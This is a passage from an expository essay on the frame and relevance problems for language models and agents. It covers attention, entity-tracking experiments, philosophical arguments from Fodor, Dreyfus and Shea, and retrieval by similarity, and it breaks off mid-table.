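- The network divides each score by √d, where d is the length of a key. Longer vectors tend to produce larger scores, and the division keeps them in a range where training works well.
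- Softmax turns each token's scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total.
- The network uses these shares to take a weighted average of the values.

Suppose the network is about to answer the neighbour, and the scaled scores for "blue", "red" and "garden" are 4, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives shares of about 94%, 5% and 2%, so the information passed forward comes mostly from "blue". A real model does this many times in parallel in each layer, with different learned weights each time. Between these steps, it passes each token's vector through other weights that don't compare tokens. When it generates text, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. None of this settles whether a large share of attention amounts to relevance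 in the philosophers' sense.

### What the model pays for knowledge and for text

McDermott worried that a machine might have to go through its whole database after every action. A trained network does not search the knowledge in its weights that way. In the standard design, each token passes through all the weights once, which takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. A model with 70 billion weights therefore uses about 140 billion operations per token, plus those needed for attention. That figure does not depend on the subject of the text or on how many facts the weights hold.

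By contrast, a theorem prover like Cyc's has more chains of axioms to try as people add axioms. Storing more facts in a network eventually takes more weights, and therefore more computation, though some models reduce this by using only part of their weights for each token. But once training is over, consulting the weights takes a fixed amount of computation, small enough for a model to produce many tokens a second.

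The text in the context window takes more computation. The network compares tokens in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 100,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, has 10 billion pairs. Since each token draws only on itself and earlier ones, the network computes about half of these, but it repeats them for each parallel set of attention weights in each layer. Doubling the text to 200,000 tokens quadruples the number of pairs to 40 billion.

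Deployed systems reduce this computation by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens, so a new token needs about 100,000 comparisons instead of billions. Some models also restrict certain layers to nearby tokens, or compare each token with only a selection of earlier ones. A model that skips tokens may miss a relevant one, such as the mention of the bomb in Dennett's story about the robot R1.

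Pretraining therefore solves much of the computational problem for general knowledge. But facts about the present situation have to be in the context window, and the computation needed to process them still grows with everything the agent has read and done.

### Recomputing the situation

Where the tea-making robot has a database entry for the spoon, a plain language model has a text stating that the spoon was in the cup and that someone took the cup out of the cupboard. When asked about the spoon, the model works out an answer from that text. It could still keep something like a running record in its internal vectors, revising it sentence by sentence, and researchers have looked for such a record.

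Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, found early evidence of such a record in two small models, T5 and BART. They used a set of texts called Alchemy, each of which describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. They trained a probe, a simple program that predicts a fact from a network's internal vectors. The probe correctly recovered the contents of about 75% of the beakers after the instructions.

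They also tested whether the models used this information. They took T5's vectors for a text in which somebody emptied the first beaker, and replaced those describing the second beaker with vectors from a text in which somebody emptied the second. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but 75% of the instructions T5 then generated were consistent with both being empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts without the replacement.

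The persistence default explains much of the probe's success. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, pointed out that each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, leaving most unchanged. A program that always guesses "no change" is right 62.7% of the time. In another 24.9% of cases, a beaker that had held liquid ended up empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction to drain it, without any tracking. Only 12.4% of cases required combining the starting contents with later changes, and the probe was right on 3.1% of these. The replacement experiment also used drained beakers, so it shows that T5's vectors affected its output but not that T5 could follow a series of changes.

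Kim and Schuster then wrote a harder test. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes and describes up to twelve operations that put in, remove or move objects. The model must then list the contents of one box. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the original contents. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on computer code as well as ordinary text, did much better. After seven changes to a box, it still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time.

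Kim and Schuster concluded that training on text alone did not bring out this ability. Later evidence suggests that this result depended partly on the artificial boxes. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) used short, readable stories and asked where an object ended up. People were right 75% of the time when they had to supply the answer, and did worse as the number of objects and moves grew. Two models with about 70 billion weights were right almost every time, however complicated the story. The comparison favours the models, because people had only 40 seconds to read each story and could not look back. The models still did well when the researchers replaced the objects' names with invented words, so they were not just guessing where such things usually go.

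### A removed pill that disappears everywhere

Good answers don't show whether a model keeps a running record. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with the boxes task in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, working mainly with CodeLlama-13B, a model trained heavily on code. They trained two kinds of probe on the model's vectors at the last word before its answer. The first predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, it was right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second predicted only whether an object was in the box the question asked about, and it was right close to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

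This suggests that the model gathers what it needs about one box when asked about it, rather than keeping track of all seven. It also doesn't seem to apply the operations one after another as the text passes through its layers. A probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, but the researchers also looked at several other positions in the text and found no running record there.

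The model handles removals with a shortcut. When the text says to remove the jar from a box, the model marks the word "jar", which makes it a less likely answer for any box. The shortcut always worked in the original test because no two boxes held the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three new situations and measured how often the models wrongly left out an object.

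| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object was never in the box named | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The object comes back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

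The first instruction is odd enough that a person might also hesitate. The second is clear, and the mistake is the kind that frame axioms exist to prevent. Taking a pill out of one box does not affect a pill in another. When the researchers erased the mark, the missing object came back in about three-quarters of the failed two-pill cases. So the mark was probably the main cause, and the model had got its right answers in the original test by a method that did not separate one box from another.

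Neither model is recent, and the larger one made fewer of these mistakes. Newer models still make errors over long series of changes. *Grid-Bench* (2026) gives models a grid of numbers and a series of events that alter it, and asks for the final grid. After 64 events, most wrong answers had errors both in cells that should have changed and in cells that should have ended with their original values. Every model, however, was more accurate on the unchanged cells than on the changed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 31 percentage points higher than copying the original grid would have, so it clearly did much more than apply the persistence default.

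### Writing the database back in

One advantage of recomputing is that there is no stored entry for the spoon to go out of date. A model that reads about the spoon and the cup can work out the indirect effect when someone asks. But someone or something has to raise the question. After the agent renames "settings.yaml", there is no record of the whole project that shows the start-up script as broken. If nothing in the text leads the model to consider the script, it may never work out that the renaming broke it.

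One remedy is to make the model write down the state of the world after each action. In Wu and Liu's *ProRAC* (2025), a program gives the model a description of every object and one action, and asks for the full description after that action. It repeats this for each action, then has the model answer the question using the final description. On problems about crates and trucks, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy at reporting the state from 74% to 95%. But on problems about moving around a grid, accuracy fell from 80% to 53%, and the smaller GPT-4o mini often did worse with the method than without it. The question sets were small, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

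Writing out the state brings back the frame problem in a new form, because the model has to copy every unchanged fact at each step. Suppose a description has 1,000 facts and the model copies each one correctly with a probability of 99.9%. If the errors are independent, the chance of copying them all correctly is about 37%. Wu and Liu link models' mistakes on these tasks to the frame, ramification and qualification problems.

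Some developers have returned to frame axioms, now written in English. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that uses a language model to predict what it will observe after an action. The prompt has a section headed "Frame Axioms and Persistence Rules" and tells the model not to predict any change that the rules exclude. The system derives the rules from its wrong predictions and ranks them by the evidence for them. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) uses nearly the same prompt, but adds similar past events as examples of what an action can change. The rules resemble McCarthy and Hayes's frame axioms, but these systems need only the few that correct a model's mistakes, not one for every non-effect.

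### Fridgeons

The persistence default relies on the observation that most things stay the same when somebody acts. Jerry Fodor objected that this depends on which properties one counts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" at any moment when his fridge is on. When he turns the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a trivial action changes a vast number of facts. Fodor wanted to know what justifies leaving fridgeons out and keeping colour and position in. His point isn't about the number of axioms, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a logician can describe the change in one short formula.

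Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, reply that once someone has inferred that a particle is a fridgeon, nothing further follows. But if someone learns that food is in the fridge, they can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and these facts have further consequences. Sperber and Wilson conclude that minds favour concepts that support many inferences, usually because the concepts belong to some theory of what causes what.

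Training seems to apply a similar filter. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe features, the properties that a network learns to detect. One model had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. Telling that bridge apart from the Brooklyn Bridge helps a network predict what people write about each. A network will not learn a distinction that never improves its predictions. Only philosophers discussing Fodor write anything that depends on whether a particle is a fridgeon, so tracking this for every particle it reads about would not improve a network's predictions.

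This explains well how a network ends up with useful properties, but it doesn't give Fodor the principle he asked for. Training selects whatever helped to predict past text, and two different rules may fit that text equally well. One network might learn that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that this holds except for heat-sensitive paint. If the training text never mentions such paint, their predictions will differ only when someone carries a chair covered in it into the sun. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty for all reasoning from past cases, including people's, so it is not a special weakness of networks.

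The file-renaming example also shows why nobody can simply exclude every property that resembles being a fridgeon. Renaming "settings.yaml" doesn't change the text of the start-up script, but it changes whether the script refers to a file that exists. Like being a fridgeon, this property depends on something elsewhere, but it has consequences that being a fridgeon lacks, and a programmer would want an agent to track it. Much computer code and writing about code depends on such references, so pretraining should favour a feature that tracks this property. It doesn't do the same for properties that matter only in one company's software.

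### When to stop thinking

Fodor also described the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". In a model that answers at once, the design fixes the stopping point. The model makes one pass through the network for each token and then produces an output, whether or not more computation would have helped. A single pass therefore can't go on listing irrelevant implications until time runs out, as R2D1 did.

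Reasoning models reopen the question. Developers train them to write out intermediate steps before answering, usually by rewarding correct final answers. Each step enters the context window, so the model can use it in the next one. At every point the model may continue or produce a marker that ends its reasoning, so when to stop is also a learned prediction, although developers often cap the length.

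Sperber and Wilson thought that Fodor had set an impossible standard. Someone who decides to cook osso buco for their grandmother might remember that she likes Italian food and praises a restaurant known for the dish, but they will not review everything they know about her tastes, including the time she said that good veal was hard to find. Sperber and Wilson propose that a mind pursues a line of thought only while its conclusions are useful enough to justify the effort. They accept that a mind following this rule will sometimes stop too late and sometimes too early.

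A developer can build a similar trade-off into training by rewarding correct answers and penalizing length. The results so far include errors of the kind that Sperber and Wilson expected. In late 2024, Xingyu Chen and colleagues found that early reasoning models used far more text than ordinary models on very easy questions, such as the sum of 2 and 3, and often produced more solutions after a correct first one. Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. When Wu and Liu prompted GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to work step by step on the crate and truck problems, its accuracy at reporting the state fell from 74% to 39%. On a similar set about drivers and deliveries, the same prompt left accuracy unchanged at 80%.

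More recent models may judge better how long to reason, but some questions cannot be answered by reasoning alone. An agent that has not opened a start-up script could reason for an hour about whether the script mentions "settings.yaml" and would still be estimating what such scripts usually contain.

### Likely in general and true here

A probability learned from millions of texts summarises how things tend to go in the situations people wrote about, but it doesn't guarantee that they will go that way in the environment where an agent is working. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a system that can generate a smooth, convincing video of a falling cup passing through a solid table. Each moment looks as if it could follow from the one before, but the sequence as a whole is physically impossible.

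*From Word to World* (2025) tested how well language models can use general knowledge to predict what a simulated environment will show after an action. In SciWorld, a text-based world of simple science tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time, and 73% of the time when given three examples from the environment. Smaller models trained on many recorded actions and results from the same environment reached 98%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the results of an action vary much more, accuracy levelled off in the mid-50s for models that saw only a few examples.

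The smaller models presumably had less general knowledge than Claude, but they predicted better because they had examples of what actions did in that world. A software project rarely comes with thousands of recorded actions and results, and an agent working on one may have only the files it chooses to open.

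## Do language models answer the philosophers' question about relevance?

An agent that sees only the files it opens needs a way to choose which ones to open. This is the relevance problem, and Hubert Dreyfus and Jerry Fodor argued long before language models existed that no program of the kind they knew could solve it. Dreyfus thought such a program could never finish working out what kind of situation it was in, and Fodor thought it could never safely stop searching its stored knowledge. Trained networks cast doubt on one step in each argument. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have solved the relevance problem, shown that it rested on a mistake, moved it somewhere else or left it as it was.

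### Dreyfus's regress

The philosopher Dreyfus criticised AI research from the mid-1960s onwards. One of his opponents was Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wanted to give machines "frames", or structured descriptions of typical situations. (These are different from frame axioms.) Crease (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, explains the dispute with the example of betting on a horse. A programmer could write a frame that lists the horse's age, its past wins and the jockey's record. But the horse's allergies, the state of the track and the jockey's mood can matter too, and they change from race to race. A second frame could recognise when these extra factors count, but the program would then need a third to recognise when to apply the second. Dreyfus called this "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant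 frames for recognizing relevant facts".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a more general version about contexts. Its steps are roughly these:

1. To act sensibly, a machine must pick out the facts that are relevant to its situation.
2. Which facts are relevant depends on the context.
3. A machine can recognise a context only by first selecting the context's relevant features.
4. Which features are relevant depends on a wider context, which the machine must recognise in the same way.
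5. So the machine would have to recognise an endless series of contexts before it could act.

Trained networks are a counterexample to step 3. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, considers someone who hears a shout of "fire!". The right response depends on whether the person shouting is a theatre manager, an actor in the play or someone on a military training ground. A rule-based program would have to classify the setting and then look up the response. A language model processes the word together with the text around it, and its weights reflect many texts in which people shouted "fire!" in different places. The surrounding text can therefore affect the output without a separate step that selects its relevant features and names the setting. The regress stops at the weights because there is no further rule to choose.

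Dreyfus might have accepted this. He thought people escape the regress because practice lets them respond to a situation directly, and he mainly criticized programs that reason from explicit descriptions. Durt, Froese and Fuchs note in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that he was enthusiastic about neural networks for a time.

But a regress can stop in the wrong place. A network may respond just as quickly to a feature that usually accompanied the right answer in training but doesn't in this case. It also responds only to what is in its context window. If the window contains just the word "fire!", the model can only guess the most common setting.

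### Fodor's holism

Fodor's argument is about searching what one already knows. In Shea's example, deforestation in Borneo is relevant to a person's choice of breakfast because the margarine may contain unsustainable palm oil. Some facts matter only in combination with others. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, points out that the result of tonight's football match seems irrelevant to whether there is beer in a friend's fridge, unless the friend's favourite team was playing and he drinks too much whenever it wins. A reasoner with a million beliefs could check each one in a million steps, but checking every pair would take about 500 billion.

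The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Given suitable other beliefs, anything a reasoner knows may bear on any question.
2. So it is never safe to decide in advance which beliefs to leave out of the search.
3. A reasoner that leaves nothing out has to check every belief for relevance.
4. No computer with a large store of beliefs can check them all in the time available.
5. So no such computer can reliably find the relevant ones.

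People find relevant beliefs often enough to get by, so Fodor concluded that existing computational theories could not explain the central part of human thinking.

Language models don't affect steps 1 and 2. Step 3 fails for the knowledge in their weights, because a network doesn't store that knowledge as a list of beliefs to check. According to Shea, each relevant training example leaves a trace on the whole pattern of weights, so assumptions about relevance are already part of how the network responds. For example, what a model learned about palm oil can influence its answer about margarine without any program looking it up.

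In 2000 Fodor also complained that nobody had built a machine that could translate everyday English into everyday Italian or summarise a text, and Shea reads him as blaming the frame problem. Machines can now do both. Fodor dismissed machines that could learn little except statistical generalisations, but Shea replies that such generalisation has proved much more powerful than people thought.

Some of Fodor's critics proposed that a mind uses rough shortcuts and accepts occasional mistakes. He replied that they still had to explain how a shortcut separates what to consider from what to ignore. In a language model, this separation comes from training. Facts that helped to predict text in similar settings strongly influence the output, and others hardly affect it. This answers Fodor if he only wanted to know where the separation comes from, but nobody can state it as a rule or show that it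 is safe.

The steps of Fodor's argument also apply, almost unchanged, to information outside the model's weights. When an agent renames one file in a project of several thousand, any of the others might be relevant. The agent can't safely skip any folder, but it may be unable to read every file.

### The debate over earlier networks

Philosophers were already arguing about neural networks and the frame problem in the 1990s, when networks were tiny by today's standards, and some claimed that networks would handle the problem easily. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, examined one reason for this hope, which was that a representation's structure might make frame axioms unnecessary. For example, moving a marker on a map automatically changes its distance from every other marker and leaves the distances between the others the same.

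Haselager and Van Rappard thought that the patterns of activity in a network looked promising as representations of this kind. But they doubted that such patterns could hold large amounts of information with a complex structure, or that the small demonstrations of the time would scale up. They concluded that the frame problem was no less serious for networks than for logic-based programs. Their doubt about scale now looks much weaker. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and later models have followed objects through stories more accurately than people did. Their doubt about structure still seems more plausible, because models sometimes follow the objects by using shortcuts, as with the two pills.

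In 2010 the philosopher Richard Samuels argued that computers need techniques that often find a good part of what is relevant, not a guaranteed method of finding it. He pointed to web search engines as evidence that a program can search a huge store of information quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who think the frame problem may arise for neural networks.

Chow replied that a program can limit its search and still consider the wrong things. It could, for instance, consider only the top three items on a grocery list, which would be very fast and almost always useless. He thought that people had confused several problems, and distinguished six:

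- how to represent concisely that most actions leave most things unchanged
- which beliefs to revise when new information arrives
- how to determine, from everything that could bear on a task, what is relevant to it
- how to limit what the reasoner considers so that it finishes in time
- how the reasoner knows that it is considering the right things
- how to organise knowledge so that the right item is available at the right moment

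Chow argued that people never completely solve the problem of knowing that they are considering the right things, because they can't be certain they haven't missed something and some relevant facts are impossible to discover. He argued that people get by because they have organised their knowledge well. He compared this to a large bookcase, where a Sherlock Holmes story is quick to find if the books are ordered by author, but no search method works well if they are in random order.

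Pretraining has probably helped most with organising general knowledge and using it quickly. It does much less to help a model revise what it has learned or confirm that it has overlooked nothing. Chow's argument also suggests that it would be unreasonable to expect models to guarantee that they have overlooked nothing, since people cannot guarantee that either.

### Four answers

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace current disputes about these systems to older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Some people attribute the models' success to human-like abilities and others to shallow pattern matching. On relevance in particular, there are four main answers:

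- Solved: models now pick out what is relevant well enough that little of the problem remains. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, comes closest to this.
- Dissolved: the problem belonged to machines that reason from explicitly stored sentences, and networks never had it. Durt and colleagues lean this way, as do Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*.
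- Relocated: networks avoid the problem in one place and meet it in another. Shea holds this view, and *Machines of Meaning* (2024) takes a similar one.
- Untouched: finding what is relevant is something that computation cannot do. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue for this, and the philosopher Michael Wheeler defends a milder relative of it.

### A route to the library

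Oka turned the frame problem into a task for language models. The prompt tells the model that it is a guide in a city and lists ten facts:

- There is an old café on the street.
- A car has broken down and is parked on the street.
- Children are playing in the square.
- The windows of a distant building have started flashing.
- It is sunny, with light rain expected in the afternoon.
- A shopping mall is giving out ice cream.
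- An apartment building could collapse at any moment.
- Ambulances keep coming and going at a large hospital.
- Trains are running late.
- Mimosa is in full bloom in a park.

A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to sort the facts into those that affect the route and those it can ignore, and then suggest a route. The prompt then adds that construction has closed the path near the café and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards. These additions are a good feature of the test because they make the café and the late trains more relevant.

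Oka gave the task to 13 models five times each. GPT-4o marked each answer out of 60, giving up to ten marks for each of six qualities, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the changes.

| Model | Average mark out of 60 |
|---|---|
| o3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
| Phi-3 mini, compressed version | 19.0 |
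| Six other small models | 0 to 10.0 |

Oka concludes that some models are beginning to have a substantial ability to handle the problem, but acknowledges that the marking needs further checks. The only marker was one of the models under test. Oka describes the two Phi-3 mini versions' answers as identical in surface content, yet one scored 28 and the other 19. If the marker can be that inconsistent, gaps of a few points between the leading models mean very little. The prompt also gives no map, so nobody could check whether a suggested route was correct. The gap between the large and small models is more convincing, though some of the small ones scored zero because they produced no answer.

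The main limitation is that the prompt supplies the candidate facts, and better marking would not fix this. A model can take all ten facts into account at once, and even Dennett's robot R2D1 could have gone through a list of ten before the bomb exploded. Fodor's argument is about cases where there is too much to check. A human guide might also think to ask whether the library is open that day, which is not on the list. To test whether a model can find relevant facts, a researcher could put the warning about the apartment building in one of several thousand city inspection reports without telling the model.

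Judging facts that someone has supplied is still part of the relevance problem, and the better models in Oka's test did it fairly well. But when Wu and Liu gave models complete descriptions of small artificial worlds, the models still made mistakes about indirect effects and preconditions. Newer models may do better, but these mistakes count against calling the problem solved based on the library test.

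### Judgement borrowed from people

Durt and colleagues start from a remark Dreyfus made in 2007. Minsky had expected a few million facts to give a machine common sense, and Dreyfus answered that the real problem was "knowing which facts were relevant in any given situation". Durt and colleagues observe that language models now seem to know this, in a practical sense of "know", in many situations, though not all. They conclude that philosophers should reconsider the old arguments' assumptions, including that a machine needs a humanlike mind to use language as people do.

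Durt and colleagues explain the models' success by the patterns in human language use. People use language to get things done, and what they write partly reflects what matters to them. For example, when the researchers asked GPT-3 a survey question about strange or unfamiliar experiences, it produced a reply about feeling more anxious since the pandemic began and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Many people had written about the pandemic and had already picked out the kinds of experience worth reporting. Durt and colleagues do not think the model felt anything.

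Durt and colleagues add that readers fill in missing context when they interpret a text, which makes it easier for a model to be convincing. Readers may therefore credit a model with relevance that they supplied themselves. This is less of a concern with agents, because whether a start-up script finds its configuration file doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation.

Martin and Williams reach a similar conclusion by asking what survives of Dreyfus's critique. They begin with a false story about him, that he predicted no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. He had only reported, in 1965, that one program had lost to a ten-year-old. But he did describe chess as uncomputable in practice, and Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasoning as a process of elimination:

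- A program cannot follow every line of play to the end, because there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games.
- It cannot use a mathematical shortcut. In nim, where players take turns removing matchsticks from rows, a short calculation with binary numbers gives the winning move. Dreyfus assumed that chess had nothing similar.
- It cannot rely on rules of thumb to discard pointless moves, because experts know when to break such rules and cannot put that knowledge into further rules.

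In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, partly with a method that Dreyfus had not considered. It stored 700,000 games played by grandmasters. If the current position had occurred in any of them, the program gave extra credit to moves that highly ranked players had often chosen and won with. Sometimes it played such a move without looking ahead. Martin and Williams call this approach the "neglected alternative". The program drew on the experts' skill through records of their games, so nobody had to turn that skill into rules. They regard language models as a later case of the same approach.

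On this account, Dreyfus may have been right that expertise goes beyond explicit rules, and wrong to infer that computers could not use it. The argument is persuasive, but chess is an easy case for relevance because almost everything that matters to the next move is on the board. Deep Blue's records were also useless in a position that nobody had reached before. Language models are better evidence against Dreyfus because they can respond sensibly to situations that are not in their training text.

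Martin and Williams describe ChatGPT as the machine component of an "extended-mind cyborg", in which people produce the training text and write the prompts. Someone who pastes a broken script into a chat and asks what is wrong with it has already chosen the relevant file. An agent told only to rename "settings.yaml" has to work out for itself which other files are relevant. So the argument that the problem has dissolved is strongest where a person has already selected what is relevant, either in the training text or in the prompt.

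### The fruit tree

Shea, in *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of computation. A content-specific computation goes directly from particular inputs to particular outputs, as when someone thinks "mammal" as soon as they think "whale". That habit doesn't help them reason about lizards. A computation that is not content-specific applies the same rule whatever the subject. Someone who remembers the sentence "if it is a whale, it is a mammal" can apply the general rule for "if" sentences, which also works on a sentence about lizards.

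According to Shea, a trained network mostly does content-specific computation. This takes a lot of training but then gives quick answers. A system that stores explicit memories and reasons about them can learn from a single event, but has to do more work each time it uses them.

He thinks that the first kind eventually runs into what he calls the "if-then problem". His example, from the psychologist Charles Gallistel, is an animal or person who notices one evening that a certain tree has come into fruit. The next morning they must decide whether to turn left towards the tree or right. A network with no separate memory has to treat the evening's observation as the start of one long input that also includes everything observed since. With just 100 observations in between, each with two possible values, there would be about 10³⁰ different inputs, and nobody could train a network on each of them.

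This overstates the difficulty for language models. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in the text, so it can learn to connect a fruiting tree with a later choice of path without separate training for each sequence that might come between them. Shea's other example, that GPT-4 could not write a novel with a coherent plot, describes an early stage of a fast-changing technology. But his practical conclusion still holds. Because context windows are limited, developers give agents explicit memories, such as notes and stored documents, which a program can put back into the window later.

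Something then has to decide which memories to put back, and Shea thinks the frame problem returns at this step. He describes a system that stores every situation it has met, along with what it did and how well that worked. In a new situation, the system looks up the most similar ones. The search takes longer as the store grows, and similarity is only a rough guide to relevance. For example, a question about beer in a friend's fridge is more similar to memories of other fridges than to the result of a football match, even when the result is more relevant.

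Shea thinks that people partly solve this returned problem, and his explanation may apply to language models too. When people think about what to cook, they imagine the taste, the effort and the cost as well as searching a list of facts, and each thing they imagine brings further considerations to mind. A reasoning model does something comparable when it writes out intermediate steps. After renaming "settings.yaml", it might write that scripts sometimes build file names out of parts, and then search for "settings" alone. The model has then used knowledge in its weights to work out what to look for outside them. Learned associations are therefore at least part of how a reasoner could think to search for bananas and mandolins.

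*Machines of Meaning* argues that the frame problem returns in a different place. It says that a model is limited to its training data and cannot keep learning as language and the world change, and it proposes calling this the "prediction frame problem". It concludes that models suit only well-defined, static environments. That is too pessimistic, because agents now complete long tasks in software projects that change as they work. But the paper is right that most models' weights stay fixed while the world changes.

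### Algorithms and living things

Jaeger and colleagues think all of this misses the point. They argue that an algorithm works in a "small world", where its rules define every problem in advance. Living things inhabit a "large world", where useful signs are scarce and ambiguous, and an organism must first turn a vague predicament into a definite problem. They call this ability relevance realization and attribute it to every organism, including bacteria. Different things can matter to different organisms in the same surroundings. To a single-celled paramecium, water is like thick syrup that it has to drill through, while a porpoise hardly notices the thickness but has to deal with the flow.

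Their main argument is that relevance depends on goals. A feature of a situation is relevant to an organism if it helps or hinders something the organism is trying to do. Organisms have their own goals because they must keep themselves alive, whereas an algorithm has only the purposes someone gave it. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that algorithms cannot solve the relevance problem because "they never even encounter it".

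This conclusion doesn't follow from the link between relevance and goals. If a developer wants a program to start, the script that looks for "settings.yaml" is relevant whether the goal is the developer's or the agent's, and an agent working towards the developer's goal still has to find that script.

Jaeger and colleagues could reply that an agent with nothing at stake will never notice a problem that nobody gave it. They claim that algorithms cannot identify problems that their rules do not already contain, "explicitly or implicitly". But the word "implicitly" makes this hard to test, because anything a trained model does might count as implicit in its weights. They also allow that algorithms can mimic what organisms do. No success by an agent would then count against their view, so it is better understood as a theory of what cognition is than as a prediction about what agents will miss.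 Their problem also differs from Fodor's. A bacterium has no large store of beliefs to search, so explaining how it copes would not explain how a person remembers Borneo at breakfast.

Wheeler is more open to the possibility that machines could solve the frame problem. He thinks the problem will persist as long as researchers assume that intelligence consists of reasoning over internal descriptions of the world. He praised the robots that Rodney Brooks and others began building in the 1980s, which responded directly to their surroundings without a detailed internal description. Dreyfus partly agreed, but thought Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded only to fixed features of their environment.

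Wheeler wrote this before language models, and agents based on them don't clearly belong to either side. They learn from text and keep notes in sentences, but they also act, see the result and act again. The work on robots suggests a practical way to reduce the relevance problem. After renaming "settings.yaml", an agent can start the program and see whether it fails, so it doesn't need to work out beforehand that the start-up script is relevant. This works only when the failure appears quickly and does no harm.

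### How to tell the answers apart

Suppose researchers give an agent two versions of the renaming task. In one, its context window contains ten files, including the script that builds the name "settings.yaml" out of parts. In the other, the agent has to find that script among several thousand files. The agent should do about equally well in both versions if the relevance problem is solved. If it does much worse in the second, then judging relevance and finding what is relevant are still separate abilities, as we would expect from Shea's account.

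A large gap would also be hard to reconcile with the view that the frame problem disappeared with explicit representation. Agents have brought explicit representation back, in the form of search terms, notes and stored documents. The system has to select among these, much as a logic-based program had to select sentences from its database. The model's weights make the selection far better informed than it was in those programs, but the system still has to make it.

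Supporters of the claim that the problem has moved could repeat it after every success, each time naming a new place where the problem might be. The claim is informative only if they specify the place in advance and agents then make more mistakes there. Shea specifies one, the point where a system chooses among explicit memories, so his version can be tested.

People face the relocated problem too. A programmer who joined a project last week has useful general knowledge but may not know which of its several thousand files matter until a colleague tells her.

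## Choosing what an agent reads: retrieval, memory and compression

Often nobody tells an agent which files matter, so its developers either build software that chooses text for it or give it tools to search for itself. It usually can't read everything. A project with 4,000 files averaging 1,000 tokens each contains 4 million tokens. According to Agentpedia, a website about AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's 2026 models, have context windows of 1 million tokens.

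An agent's record of its own work also takes up room. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next. That is about 52,000 tokens per turn, so the total probably counts the same text each time the model rereads it, but each reading still costs money. Much of what agents read is also useless to them. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Context Bottleneck*, estimate that more than 90% of the code behind a web page is noise, such as advertisements, styling and navigation links.

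### Finding text by similarity

The usual way to choose text is retrieval, which means fetching stored text and placing it in the context window. The standard version works like this:

1. A program splits the stored documents into pieces, each perhaps a few sentences long.
2. An embedding model, which is a neural network trained for this purpose, turns each piece into a vector. Pieces with similar meanings get similar vectors.
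3. When a task arrives, the same model turns the request into a vector.
4. The program scores each piece by the cosine similarity between its vector and the request's.
5. It keeps the few pieces with the highest scores. A second, slower model may then read each of these alongside the request and put them in a better order, which developers call reranking.
6. The program inserts the best pieces into the context window.

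The formula for the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is:

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, as attention does with a query and a key. The denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of that vector's squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

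Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which have no simple meaning. For illustration, suppose there are only three, and that they measure how much a text is about configuration files, release dates and office chat. The request to rename "settings.yaml" gets the vector (4, 1, 0). The project's documents and messages include these four pieces:

| Piece of text | Vector | Similarity to the request |
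|---|---|---|
| A guide to the values in "settings.yaml" | (5, 1, 1) | 0.98 |
| "Ha, someone is finally renaming settings.yaml! I never liked that name." | (4, 0, 2) | 0.87 |
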